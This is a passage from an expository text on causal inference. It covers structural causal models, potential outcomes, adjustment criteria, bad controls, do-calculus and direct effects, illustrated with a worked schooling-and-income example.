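Peters and colleagues suggest summarising such a curve by its slope, the derivative of E(Y | do(x)) with respect to x, which here is 0.4 + 0.6x. A version of the path rule still holds for small changes in smooth models. By the chain rule, one multiplies the slopes along each directed path, evaluated at a particular person's values, and adds the products. The slope of rank with respect to schooling is now x, so the sum is 0.4 + x × 0.6. For larger changes, one has to solve the altered equations at both values of X and compare the results.

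The effect can also differ between people with the same schooling. Adding the term 0.3XZ to the original income equation makes an extra year worth 0.7 + 0.3z to someone with family wealth z. The population average is still 0.7 because wealth averages 0, but a year is worth 1.0 at z = 1 and 0.4 at z = −1. Wang and colleagues call the average effect among people with the same family wealth a conditional average treatment effect.

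### Arrows, directed paths and effects

Peters and colleagues define X as having a total effect on Y if X and Y are dependent when X is randomised. Equivalently, P(y | do(x)) differs between at least two values of x.

Whether one variable has a total effect on another can depend on which values of the first are compared. Suppose a trial randomises patients among no pill, a placebo and a drug. Recovery may depend on the treatment only because taking any pill helps. Peters and colleagues therefore compare only the placebo and the drug to find out whether the drug works biochemically.

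X has a total effect on Y only if there is a directed path from X to Y. Randomising X removes every arrow into it, so each remaining path from X starts with an outgoing arrow. If such a path reaches Y but is not directed, two of its arrows must point into the same variable, and that collider blocks the path. Without a directed path, X and Y are therefore independent under this randomisation.

Two variables can be associated even if no directed path connects them. A 1999 study found more short-sightedness among children who slept with a night light. Later studies attributed the correlation to short-sighted parents, who are more likely both to leave a light on and to have short-sighted children. If the graph's only arrows run from the parents' short-sightedness to the night light and to the child's eyesight, no directed path leads from the light to the child's eyesight, so removing the light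 would not change it.

The converse fails, because a directed path can exist without a total effect. In the cancelling version of the worked example, schooling has no total effect on income, so even an arrow does not guarantee one:

| If this holds for X and Y | Arrow X→Y? | Directed path from X to Y? | Nonzero total effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow X→Y | Yes | Always | Not always: the cancelling version |
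| Directed path from X to Y | Not always: Z→X→M | Yes | Not always: the cancelling version |
| Nonzero total effect of X on Y | Not always: wealth raises rank by 0.5 | Always | Yes |

In the original worked example all ten pairs have a nonzero total effect in one direction, although only seven have an arrow.

A variable can also affect a second variable that affects a third, without itself affecting the third. For example, a firm might have junior clerks, senior clerks and managers. Luck alone determines who becomes a manager, and schooling determines whether the others are junior or senior clerks. The firm pays both kinds of clerk the same but managers more. Schooling then affects rank and rank affects pay, but schooling does not affect pay. This cannot happen in a linear chain, where the effect of the first variable on the last is a product of nonzero coefficients.

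Counterfactual claims about a single case are also not always transitive. In a model from Peters and colleagues, relabelled here, B = A² + U_B and C = 2B + A + U_C, and the observed values are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 4. If A had been 2, B would have been 5. If B had been 5 with A still at 1, C would have been 10. But if A had been 2, C would have been 11, because A also affects C directly.

### Potential outcomes

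Many statisticians and economists define effects using potential outcomes instead of a graph or a system of equations. The *potential outcome* Y(x) is the value Y would take for a given person if X were set to x. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. With a yes-or-no treatment, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), and the average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both for the same person, so this approach treats causal inference as a problem of missing data.

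An SCM supplies the missing values, because one can solve the altered equations with a person's own noise. In the worked example,

Y(x) = 0.7x + 0.8Z + 0.6U_M + U_Y.

For the person in the earlier table this is 0.7x + 0.6, so Y(2) = 2.0 and Y(1) = 1.3.

*Consistency* links potential outcomes to data by requiring Y = Y(X), meaning that a person's actual income equals the potential outcome for the schooling that person had. In an SCM this holds automatically, since setting X to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. Without an SCM it is an assumption, and it needs a well-defined treatment. Researchers usually also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines are a standard counterexample because vaccinating one person can protect others.

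*Ignorability* given a set of covariates requires X to be independent of Y(x) among people with the same values of those covariates. Family wealth Z appears in the formula for Y(x) and also affects schooling X, so X and Y(x) are dependent in the whole population. Among people with equal family wealth, schooling varies only through U_X, which does not appear in the formula, so ignorability holds given Z. Averaging E(Y | x, z) over the population distribution of wealth then gives the mean of Y(x), as the truncated factorisation does.

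### Where the frameworks differ

The do notation cannot express every quantity that potential outcomes can. Wang and colleagues give the example of the effect of treatment on the treated, E(Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1), which compares the average outcome of people who took the treatment with the average outcome the same people would have had without it.

SCMs with independent noise also assume much more than ignorability. Wang and colleagues count the difference for a yes-or-no covariate, treatment and outcome. An unrestricted distribution over all the potential outcomes has 127 free parameters. Ignorability reduces this to 123, while independent noise reduces it to 19. In their example of a job-training programme, one of the 104 additional constraints is that whether a person would enrol if well educated is independent of whether the same person would find work if poorly educated. No experiment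 can test this, because nobody can be both well educated and poorly educated. The average effect does not depend on any of the 104 constraints, so researchers who want only that effect need not assume them. *Single-world intervention graphs*, which Thomas Richardson and Robins proposed in 2013, let researchers read ignorability from a graph without assuming these constraints.

Pearl regards the two frameworks as mathematically equivalent, and Peters and colleagues report that theorems carry over from one to the other. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, shows how careless translation can still go wrong. Two analysts study whether an employer's scoring of job applicants is fair. Gender T affects work experience X, and both affect the score Y:

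- X = αT + U_X
- Y = X + βT + U_Y.

The first analyst intervenes on gender and lets experience change in response, which gives an effect of α + β. The second posits potential outcomes, assumes ignorability given experience, and gets an effect of β from the same data.

Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. If Y(t) means the score under do(T = t), the second analyst's assumption is false whenever α is not zero, because men and women with equal experience then differ in U_X, which is part of Y(t). β measures a different effect, that of changing gender while experience stays the same. The equivalence holds when the potential outcomes come from the SCM's interventions, so anyone who writes Y(t) should specify which change it refers to.

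### Three levels of question

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, which they call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy:

| Level | Question in the worked example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What do people with schooling 1 earn on average? | 1.1 |
| Intervention | What would people earn on average if everyone's schooling were set to 1? | 0.7 |
| Counterfactual | What would someone with schooling 2 and income 2 have earned with schooling 1? | 1.3 |

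An SCM is enough to answer all three. For a counterfactual, we first use the observed facts to update the probabilities of the noise values, then replace the equation and recompute the outcome. The worked example doesn't need this update because one less year of schooling lowers everyone's income by exactly 0.7.

The updating matters in the drug example. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if treated. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors were choosing well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be disastrous. No trial could measure either figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients.

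Wang and colleagues borrow a smaller example from Peters and colleagues. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin toss, and you say "heads" and lose. You would have won this toss by saying "tails", but the effect of the intervention is zero because, as a policy, saying "tails" is no better than saying "heads".

The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues states that complete knowledge of one level almost never answers every question at the next. "Almost never" here means with probability 0 when an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models with finitely many variables and values.

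Associations never settle all questions about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two models in which U₁ and U₂ are fair coins, coded 0 or 1. In the first, treatment X equals U₁ and recovery Y equals U₂, so treatment has no effect. In the second, patients get treatment only if the coins match, and Y equals U₁, except that treatment also cures patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Those patients never get treatment without an intervention, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records, as they are in the first model. But treating everyone in the second model would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

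Experiments sometimes determine every counterfactual. If X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies X, intervening on X shows this, so we know what would have happened in any single case. The proof that such models have probability zero uses small changes to the equations. It takes two noise settings that lead to different potential outcomes and swaps those outcomes with a small probability, without changing any experimental result.

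The theorem concerns what can be inferred from observational data alone, so it does not prove that causal inference from such data is impossible. The truncated factorisation derives the effects of interventions from associations by adding a graph, which is knowledge that the data do not contain.

### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

The two earlier drug models gave the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for individuals, and one had an arrow the other lacked. Peters and colleagues construct another such pair in which both models have the *same* graph, X₁→X₃←X₂, with no superfluous arrows. X₁ and X₂ are fair coins, coded 0 or 1, and the noise N₃ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the coins differ, X₃ equals X₂ when N₃ = 0 and X₁ otherwise. If they match, X₃ equals N₃ in model A and 2 − N₃ in model B.

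| N₃ | X₃ when X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 (both models) | X₃ when X₁ = X₂ = 0, model A | X₃ when X₁ = X₂ = 0, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last two columns contain the same three values in a different order, so X₃ has the same distribution in both models however an experimenter sets the coins. Suppose we observe X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0, which means that N₃ must be 0. If X₁ had been 0, X₃ would have been 0 under model A and 2 under model B. No amount of experimental data on these three variables can distinguish the two models.

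Some counterfactuals can be tested. Peters and colleagues imagine an eye treatment that cures 99% of patients and blinds the 1% with a rare condition, who would have recovered untreated. If a treated patient goes blind, the model implies that this patient has the condition and would have kept their sight without the treatment. A laboratory test for the condition may be too slow to inform the doctor's decision, but a negative result afterwards would refute the model.

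## Choosing which variables to condition on

A researcher who wants the total effect of schooling on income from survey data usually runs a regression, and has to decide which other variables to include. In the worked example the answer depends heavily on that choice:

| Income regressed on | Slope on schooling | Variance of income left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 1.1 | 1.68 |
| Schooling, wealth | 0.7 | 1.36 |
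| Schooling, wealth, rank | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Schooling, wealth, rank, credit score | −0.3 | 0.50 |

Only the second slope equals the total effect. The first includes the influence of family wealth, and the third leaves out the effect of schooling through rank. The fourth regression uses every variable in the model, and its slope has the wrong sign. It also predicts income best, so goodness of fit is not a reliable way to choose controls. All four slopes are population values, so a larger sample would not change them.

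The −0.3 comes from the credit score, S = X + Y + U_S. Write μ = 0.4X + 0.6M + 0.8Z for the part of income that schooling, rank and wealth determine, so that Y = μ + U_Y. Anyone who knows all four predictors can work out S − X − μ, which equals U_Y + U_S. These two noise terms have the same variance, so the best linear guess for U_Y is half their sum. The prediction for income is therefore

μ + ½(S − X − μ) = −0.3X + 0.3M + 0.4Z + 0.5S.

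The coefficient on schooling is 0.4/2 − 1/2 = −0.3. Among people with the same wealth, rank and credit score, those with more schooling probably have less income, because schooling accounts for more of their score.

### The adjustment formula

To adjust for a set of variables C, one takes the distribution of Y among people with X = x and C = c, and averages it over the distribution of C in the whole population. C is an *adjustment set* if the result is the distribution under intervention:

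P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

When the noise terms are independent, the parents of X always form an adjustment set, as long as Y is not one of them. This follows from the truncated factorisation, which deletes the factor P(x | pa) and so amounts to dividing by it:

P(v | do(x)) = P(v) / P(x | pa),

where v is any combination of values with X = x. Let r stand for the values of all variables other than X and its parents. Then P(v) = P(r | x, pa) P(x | pa) P(pa), and the division leaves P(r | x, pa) P(pa). Summing over everything except Y gives the adjustment formula with C = pa.

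If the mean of Y is linear in X and C, regression does this averaging automatically. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016) show this for normal variables in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*. If E(Y | x, c) = α + γx + βc, then averaging over C gives α + γx + βE(C), which rises by γ for each unit of x, so the total effect is the coefficient on X. Without linearity, the coefficient may summarise the effect poorly, and the researcher has to do the averaging explicitly.

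### The back-door criterion

Researchers often cannot measure all the parents of X. Pearl's *back-door criterion*, from 1993, identifies other sets that will do. A set C satisfies it if

- no member of C is a descendant of X, and
- C blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X (a "back-door path").

According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the easiest way to check the second condition is to erase the arrows out of X and see whether C d-separates X from Y in the remaining graph. In the worked example, this leaves only one path from schooling to income, X←Z→Y, and conditioning on wealth blocks it.

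A variable can be a useful control without being a common cause. Suppose wealth (Z) affects schooling (X) only through a college fund (F), which affects income (Y) only through schooling. The back-door path is X←F←Z→Y, and adjusting for the fund blocks it even if nobody has measured wealth.

### What the complete criterion adds

Some valid adjustment sets fail the back-door criterion. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives an example in which a researcher is estimating a drug's effect on a health outcome but doesn't know whether long-term alcohol abuse came before or after the drug. If it came before, it affects both the response to the drug and the outcome, so the researcher must adjust for it. If it came after, the drug may have influenced the drinking, but the outcome was measured too soon for liver damage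 from drinking to affect it. The back-door criterion forbids adjusting in the second case because drinking is a descendant of the drug. But adjusting is valid in both cases, so the researcher can do it without knowing which came first.

Their *adjustment criterion* replaces the ban on descendants of X with a narrower one. For a single treatment X, a set C satisfies it if

- C contains no variable that lies on a directed path from X to Y, apart from X itself, and no descendant of such a variable, and
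- C blocks every path from X to Y that is not directed.

This criterion is complete as well as sound. If a set fails it, adjusting for that set gives the wrong answer in some model with the same graph. Shpitser later revised the criterion in an unpublished addendum, and Perković and colleagues proved the revised version. They also name one candidate set to try, all ancestors of X or Y except X, Y and the forbidden variables. If that set fails the criterion, every other set does too. In the worked example, the candidate set contains only wealth.

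Estimating an effect within a subgroup can require adjusting for variables other than those that define the subgroup. LaPlante and Perković (2023), in *Conditional Adjustment in a Markov Equivalence Class*, consider a researcher who wants to know a treatment's effect at each age, when age and smoking both influence treatment and outcome. Treated and untreated people of the same age may still differ in smoking, so the researcher has to adjust for smoking within each age group, weighting by the proportion of smokers at that age.

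### Good and bad controls

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) classifies controls in 18 small graphs as good if they reduce bias, bad if they increase it, and neutral if they do neither. The table below applies the main categories to the worked example, with a few invented variables added. Office size, house price and student debt each equal the variable that causes them plus noise of variance 1. Distance to college accounts for half the variance of U_X, and the local labour market for half the variance of U_Y.

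| Control added | Its role | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family wealth | Confounder | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Rank | Mediator | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Office size (an effect of rank) | Descendant of a mediator | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Credit score | Collider | 0.7 | −0.28 |
| House price (an effect of income) | Descendant of the outcome | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Distance to college, wealth unmeasured | Instrument | 1.1 | 1.23 |
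| Distance to college, wealth included | Cause of the treatment only | 0.7 | 0.7, standard error 41% larger |
| Student debt (an effect of schooling) | Effect of the treatment only | 0.7 | 0.7, standard error 41% larger |
| Local labour market | Cause of the outcome only | 0.7 | 0.7, standard error 20% smaller |

Adjusting for house price causes bias even though schooling affects house price only through income. Income is a collider between schooling and U_Y, and house price is a descendant of income. Among people with equally expensive houses, those with more schooling therefore tend to have had worse luck. This bias vanishes if schooling has no effect on income, so adjusting for a descendant of the outcome still allows a valid test of whether the effect is zero.

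An *instrument* is a variable that affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Conditioning on an instrument for schooling, such as distance to college, worsens the bias from unmeasured wealth because it removes variation in schooling unrelated to wealth, so a larger share of the remaining variation comes from wealth. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

These cases conflict with a popular rule, given by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke in their 2009 textbook, that good controls are variables already fixed when the treatment was determined. Cinelli and colleagues object that this timing is neither necessary nor sufficient. Controlling for distance to college can increase the bias even though it is fixed before schooling, while controlling for student debt, which comes after schooling, only reduces precision.

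Bad controls may explain some puzzling findings. For example, babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition all lower birth weight, but smoking is the least dangerous of the three. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is therefore more likely to have one of the other problems.

Selecting the sample can have the same effect as adding a control. In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, the average recorded height of adult men fell while nutrition and living standards improved. Many of the records come from the army. If taller men had better civilian jobs, the army got the shorter ones, so using these records means conditioning on enlistment, which is an effect of height. The researcher can't fix this by dropping a variable from the regression.

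### The dispute over M-bias

Some statisticians, including Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, advise adjusting for every available variable that describes people before treatment. Their reasoning is that treated and untreated people who match on more characteristics are more likely to be comparable. Pearl and others reply with a graph in which this advice creates bias:

X←U₁→C←U₂→Y.

U₁ and U₂ are hidden, and C comes before the treatment. C is a collider, so it blocks the path unless the researcher adjusts for it. The error caused by adjusting for C is called M-bias, because the graph looks like an M when C is drawn below its two causes.

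Nobody disputes that this can happen, only how much it matters. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculate the bias in a linear model where all variables have variance 1 and X has no effect on Y. If the arrows have coefficients a (U₁→X), b (U₁→C), c (U₂→C) and d (U₂→Y), adjusting for C gives a slope of

−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

instead of 0. This is −0.0016 if all four coefficients are 0.2, and −0.0082 if they are 0.3. The same formula gives −0.07 at 0.5 and −0.33 at 0.71, the largest value that four equal coefficients can take. At that point U₁ and U₂ determine C completely, which Ding and Miratrix consider rare in the social sciences.

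The M-shaped graph also requires U₁ and U₂ to be exactly independent, although they are often traits of the same person. If they are correlated, the estimate is biased whether or not the researcher adjusts for C. With a, b, c and the correlation all equal to 0.2, the adjusted estimate has 71% as much bias as the unadjusted one. If C directly affects Y, both estimates are again biased, and the researcher cannot tell from the graph alone which bias is larger.

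These results favour adjusting for an ordinary background variable that might be a confounder. They are less reassuring when the study's design already conditions on the collider in an M-structure. Cinelli and colleagues cite research on whether civic engagement spreads between friends. Altruistic people may be more likely both to be civically active and to befriend each other, so friendship is a collider between the two people's traits. A study that looks only at pairs of friends has already conditioned on friendship, so it has no unadjusted estimate for comparison.

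In 2011, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed a compromise, the *disjunctive cause criterion*, which is to adjust for every variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both. The criterion excludes C in the M-shaped graph and doesn't require drawing the whole graph. But it would include distance to college, and adjusting for that amplifies the bias if wealth is unmeasured.

### The other coefficients in the table

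Researchers often report all the coefficients of a regression in one table, which encourages readers to interpret them all the same way. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, because a paper's first table usually describes the data and its second shows the regression. Perković and colleagues explain that one coefficient may be a total effect, another may be a direct effect, and a third may have no causal meaning.

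The regression of income on schooling, wealth and rank shows the problem:

| Variable | Coefficient | Total effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Schooling | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Wealth | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Only the coefficient on rank is a total effect. The regression holds schooling and rank fixed, so the 0.8 for wealth omits wealth's effect through schooling. A reader who took 0.8 as the total effect of wealth would underestimate that effect by almost half.

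Adjusting for a confounder can remove confounding even when the confounder's own coefficient has no causal interpretation. Suppose an unmeasured factor, such as the region where a family lives, affects both family wealth and the child's later income. In the regression on schooling and wealth, the coefficient on wealth now mixes the influence of wealth with that of region. The coefficient on schooling is still 0.7, because adjusting for wealth also blocks the new path, X←Z←region→Y. Estimating the effect of wealth would require a separate regression with its own controls.

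### When the graph is only partly known

So far the researcher has known the graph. Observational data alone leave the three DAGs found earlier for the worked example. Each implies a different set of parents for schooling, and so a different regression:

| Possible graph | Parents of schooling | Total effect of schooling on income |
|---|---|---|
| Z→X→M | Wealth | 0.7 |
| Z←X→M | None | 1.1 |
| Z←X←M | Rank | 0.8 |

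Wright's path rule gives the same numbers. In all three graphs, the arrows into income have coefficients 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the graph Z←X→M were correct, schooling would raise wealth and rank by 0.5 each, and its total effect on income would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1.

The *IDA* method, which Marloes Maathuis and colleagues published in 2009, automates this. Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2014), in *Estimating the Effect of Joint Interventions from Observational Data*, describe its three steps:

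1. Estimate the Markov equivalence class.
2. Find every set of variables that could be the parents of X.
3. Regress Y on X and each of these sets in turn.

The list of slopes contains the true effect if the estimated class is correct, the equations are linear and there are no hidden common causes. Here the list is 0.7, 1.1 and 0.8, so an extra year of schooling raises income by at least 0.7 whichever graph is right. The second step uses only the edges around X, which avoids listing all the DAGs in a large class and makes the method less sensitive to mistakes elsewhere in the graph. Geneticists have used IDA to choose which genes to disable in experiments.

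The list is guaranteed to contain only one value if every path that might be directed from X to Y begins with an arrow whose direction is known. Schooling fails this condition because of the paths X–Z→Y and X–M→Y. All four of income's edges have known directions, so income satisfies the condition, and its effect on the credit score is 1 in every graph.

Background knowledge can shorten the list. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge and Its Applications*, distinguish three kinds of fact about a pair of variables:

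- *Direct:* X has an arrow to Y. Knowing that wealth directly affects schooling completes the graph, as noted earlier, so the effect is 0.7.
- *Ancestral:* X causes Y, perhaps through other variables. Knowing that wealth somehow affects rank also leaves only Z→X→M.
- *Non-ancestral:* X does not cause Y. Knowing that rank doesn't affect schooling rules out the third graph and leaves 0.7 and 1.1.

Ancestral facts are the hardest to use in larger graphs. In one example from Fang and colleagues, knowing that X causes Y implies that X has an arrow to A or to B, but doesn't determine which. A graph with some arrowheads left undecided can't express this "or". Earlier methods therefore listed every DAG in the class, which is infeasible when there are many variables. Fang and colleagues store the either-or statements alongside the graph and give algorithms that avoid the full list. They prove that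 these statements never make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, although they can rule out some of its possible values.

### The front-door formula

If a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome, there may be no adjustment set. A mediator can sometimes solve the problem.

Suppose unemployed people may enrol in a training programme (X), which helps them find a job (Y) only by helping them earn a certificate (M). People with good job prospects are less likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, but nobody has measured prospects. Half of the people enrol, with these invented results:

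| | Earned the certificate | Found a job, with certificate | Found a job, without | Found a job, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 90% | 50% | 20% | 47% |
| Did not enrol | 10% | 80% | 50% | 53% |

The programme appears to reduce employment by 6 points. The *front-door formula* estimates its effect in two steps:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The inner sum gives the effect of the certificate, adjusting for enrolment. If everyone had a certificate, 65% would find a job (½ × 50% + ½ × 80%), and if nobody had one, 35% would (½ × 20% + ½ × 50%). The outer sum weights these two rates by the probability of having or not having a certificate at each enrolment status. If everyone enrolled, 62% would find a job (0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 35%), compared with 38% if nobody did (0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 35%). The programme therefore raises employment by 24 percentage points.

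Tikka and Karvanen (2017), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, state the conditions:

- the mediator blocks every directed path from X to Y;
- no back-door path from X to the mediator is open;
- X blocks every back-door path from the mediator to Y.

These conditions are hard to meet. The first would fail if the programme also introduced people to employers, and the other two would fail if people with better prospects were also better at earning certificates. In the original worked example, rank can't be used this way for schooling because the arrow X→Y bypasses it.

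### The rules of do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas both follow from *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting probabilities that contain do(...). Let X, Y, T and W be disjoint sets of variables. Each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from T in a graph with certain arrows removed.

- **Rule 1** adds or drops an observation: P(y | do(x), t, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X.
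- **Rule 2** exchanges an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), t, w). Remove the arrows into X and the arrows out of T.
- **Rule 3** adds or drops an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X, then the arrows into those members of T that are not ancestors of W in the graph that remains.

For the front-door formula, Bareinboim and colleagues start from

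P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x)).

1. By Rule 2, P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), because no open back-door path connects enrolment and certificates.
2. By Rule 2 again, P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)). Once enrolment is set, seeing a certificate and giving one have the same implications for employment.
3. By Rule 3, P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), because enrolment affects employment only through the certificate.
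4. Enrolment satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of the certificate, so P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The rules also solve problems where neither formula works. In the "napkin" graph, W→T→X→Y, one hidden variable affects W and X, and another affects W and Y. Adjusting for W opens a path between the hidden variables, leaving W out leaves the path X←T←W open to the hidden cause of Y, and there is no mediator. Yet do-calculus gives

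P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(x, y | t, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | t, w) P(w),

for any value t.

### What completeness guarantees

In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl proved that do-calculus is complete, as did Huang and Valtorta, meaning that if the graph and the observational distribution determine an effect, some sequence of the three rules derives it. The rules do not include a procedure for choosing the sequence, but an algorithm by Shpitser and Pearl either produces a formula for the effect or finds a "hedge", a pattern in the graph whose presence means that no formula exists. Tikka and Karvanen implemented the algorithm in software.

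The simplest graph in which the effect of X on Y cannot be determined from observational data has an arrow X→Y and a hidden common cause of X and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph that generate identical observational data. When X is set to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

Completeness concerns only what follows from the graph, and further assumptions can identify more effects. In the worked example with wealth unmeasured, the graph does not determine the effect of schooling on income, even if distance to college is measured. If the equations are linear, however, distance can serve as an instrument, although it made the regression worse as a control. A unit of distance changes schooling by 1 and income by 0.7, so the total effect of schooling on income is 0.7 divided by 1, or 0.7.

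## How direct effects are defined by holding other variables fixed

The total effect of schooling on income, 0.7, includes its effect through occupational rank. Some questions are only about the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through other variables. In 1996, a US federal court ruled that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, quotes this ruling and adds a medical example. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which cause thrombosis too. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women in a population are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a biological relationship that should carry over to other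 populations.

"Everything else the same" can be defined precisely in several ways. These definitions mostly agree in linear models without interactions, which is why the older literature on such models didn't distinguish between them.

### Fixing rank, or comparing people of equal rank

The *controlled direct effect* of changing X from x to x′, with a mediator M fixed at m, is

E(Y | do(x′, m)) − E(Y | do(x, m)).

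The intervention do(x, m) replaces the equations for both X and M. In the worked example, income becomes 0.4x + 0.6m + 0.8Z + U_Y, and its average is 0.4x + 0.6m. An extra year of schooling therefore adds 0.4 to average income at any fixed rank. This difference is the size of the direct effect, which the earlier yes-or-no test for a direct cause did not measure.

People also say "holding rank constant" when they condition on rank, meaning they compare workers who have the same rank. This can give a different answer. Among people of equal rank, each extra year of schooling is associated with 0.8 more income, partly because people with more schooling tend to come from richer families. Among people of equal rank and equal wealth, the figure is 0.4.

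That repair fails if something unmeasured affects both rank and income. Suppose social skills H, with mean 0 and variance 1, are independent of wealth and schooling, and that

- M = 0.5X + H + U_M
- Y = 0.4X + 0.6M + 0.8Z + H + U_Y.

Intervening on both schooling and rank still gives an average income of 0.4x + 0.6m, so the controlled direct effect is still 0.4. But a regression of income on schooling, rank and wealth now has a slope of 0.15 on schooling. This is because M − 0.5X equals H + U_M. H and U_M have equal variance, so the best linear estimate of H from X and M is half their sum, 0.5M − 0.25X. Replacing H with this estimate in the income equation changes the slope on schooling to 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If the coefficient of H in the income equation were doubled, the slope would be −0.1.

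Rank is a collider on the path X→M←H→Y, so conditioning on it opens the path. Someone who reached a given rank with little schooling probably has good social skills, which also raise pay. Setting everyone's rank by intervention removes both arrows into M, so a person's rank is no longer evidence of their social skills.

Randomising schooling wouldn't help, because the confounding is between rank and income. Adjusting for wealth alone still gives the correct total effect of 0.7. But a researcher who subtracts the biased direct effect estimate of 0.15 from that total will attribute 0.55 of the effect to rank, when the correct figure is 0.3.

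### When the two agree

To check whether conditioning can replace intervening, erase every arrow out of X and M. If a set C contains no descendant of X or M and d-separates both of them from Y in the graph that remains, then

P(y | do(x, m)) = Σ_c P(y | x, m, c) P(c).

Wealth passes this test in the original example. Once H is present, it fails because the path M←H→Y remains.

In a linear model, Pearl's single-door criterion also provides a test for a single arrow. The coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and C equals the coefficient on the arrow X→Y if C contains no descendant of Y and d-separates X from Y after that arrow is deleted. Rank and wealth together meet both conditions. Adding the credit score, a descendant of income, violates the first condition and gives the slope of −0.3 found earlier.

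When there are no hidden common causes, the other parents of Y are always a valid set to hold fixed. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Local Causal Network Learning for Finding Pairs of Total and Direct Effects*, use this to extend the IDA method to direct effects. For each graph in a Markov equivalence class, they also regress Y on all its parents, which gives the direct effect. The three graphs that fit the worked example imply different total effects, but income has the same parents in all three, so the direct effect is 0.4 in each.

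Sometimes no single regression works even though every variable is measured. Leave wealth aside, and suppose schooling builds confidence L, which helps with both rank and income:

- L = X + U_L
- M = L + U_M
- Y = 0.4X + 0.6M + 0.5L + U_Y.

With rank fixed, a year of schooling adds 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. A regression on schooling and rank gives 0.65, because L is a common cause of rank and income. Adding L to the regression gives 0.4, because it removes the part of schooling's effect that runs through confidence. Robins's g-formula avoids both errors by averaging over confidence as it would be at each level of schooling:

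E(Y | do(x, m)) = Σ_l E(Y | x, m, l) P(l | x).

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a trial that can check whether adjusting for the treatment and mediator alone is enough. The trial randomises people to the four combinations of a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no mediator. If outcomes in any group differ from those of people who reached the same combination when only the treatment was randomised, adjusting for these two variables is not enough.

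The controlled direct effect requires a meaningful intervention on the mediator, which may not exist. If the mediator is death from another disease, it is hard to say what a heart drug would have done for a patient had that death not happened. *Principal stratum* effects avoid this problem because they are defined only for people whose mediator would be the same with or without the treatment. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins proposed these effects in 1986 and immediately criticised them. The effects of raising a dose from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 can both be positive while the effect of raising it from 0 to 2 is negative, because each comparison concerns different people. In the worked example there is nobody to compare, because an extra year of schooling changes everyone's rank.

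### Letting the mediator keep its natural value

Nobody plans to give all workers the same rank. A more natural question may be what schooling would do for income if each person kept the rank they would have had anyway. Robins and Sander Greenland defined this in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it the *natural direct effect*. Write Y(x, m) for the income a person would have with schooling x and rank m, and M(x) for the rank the same person would have with schooling x. For a change in schooling from 0 to 1,

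- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

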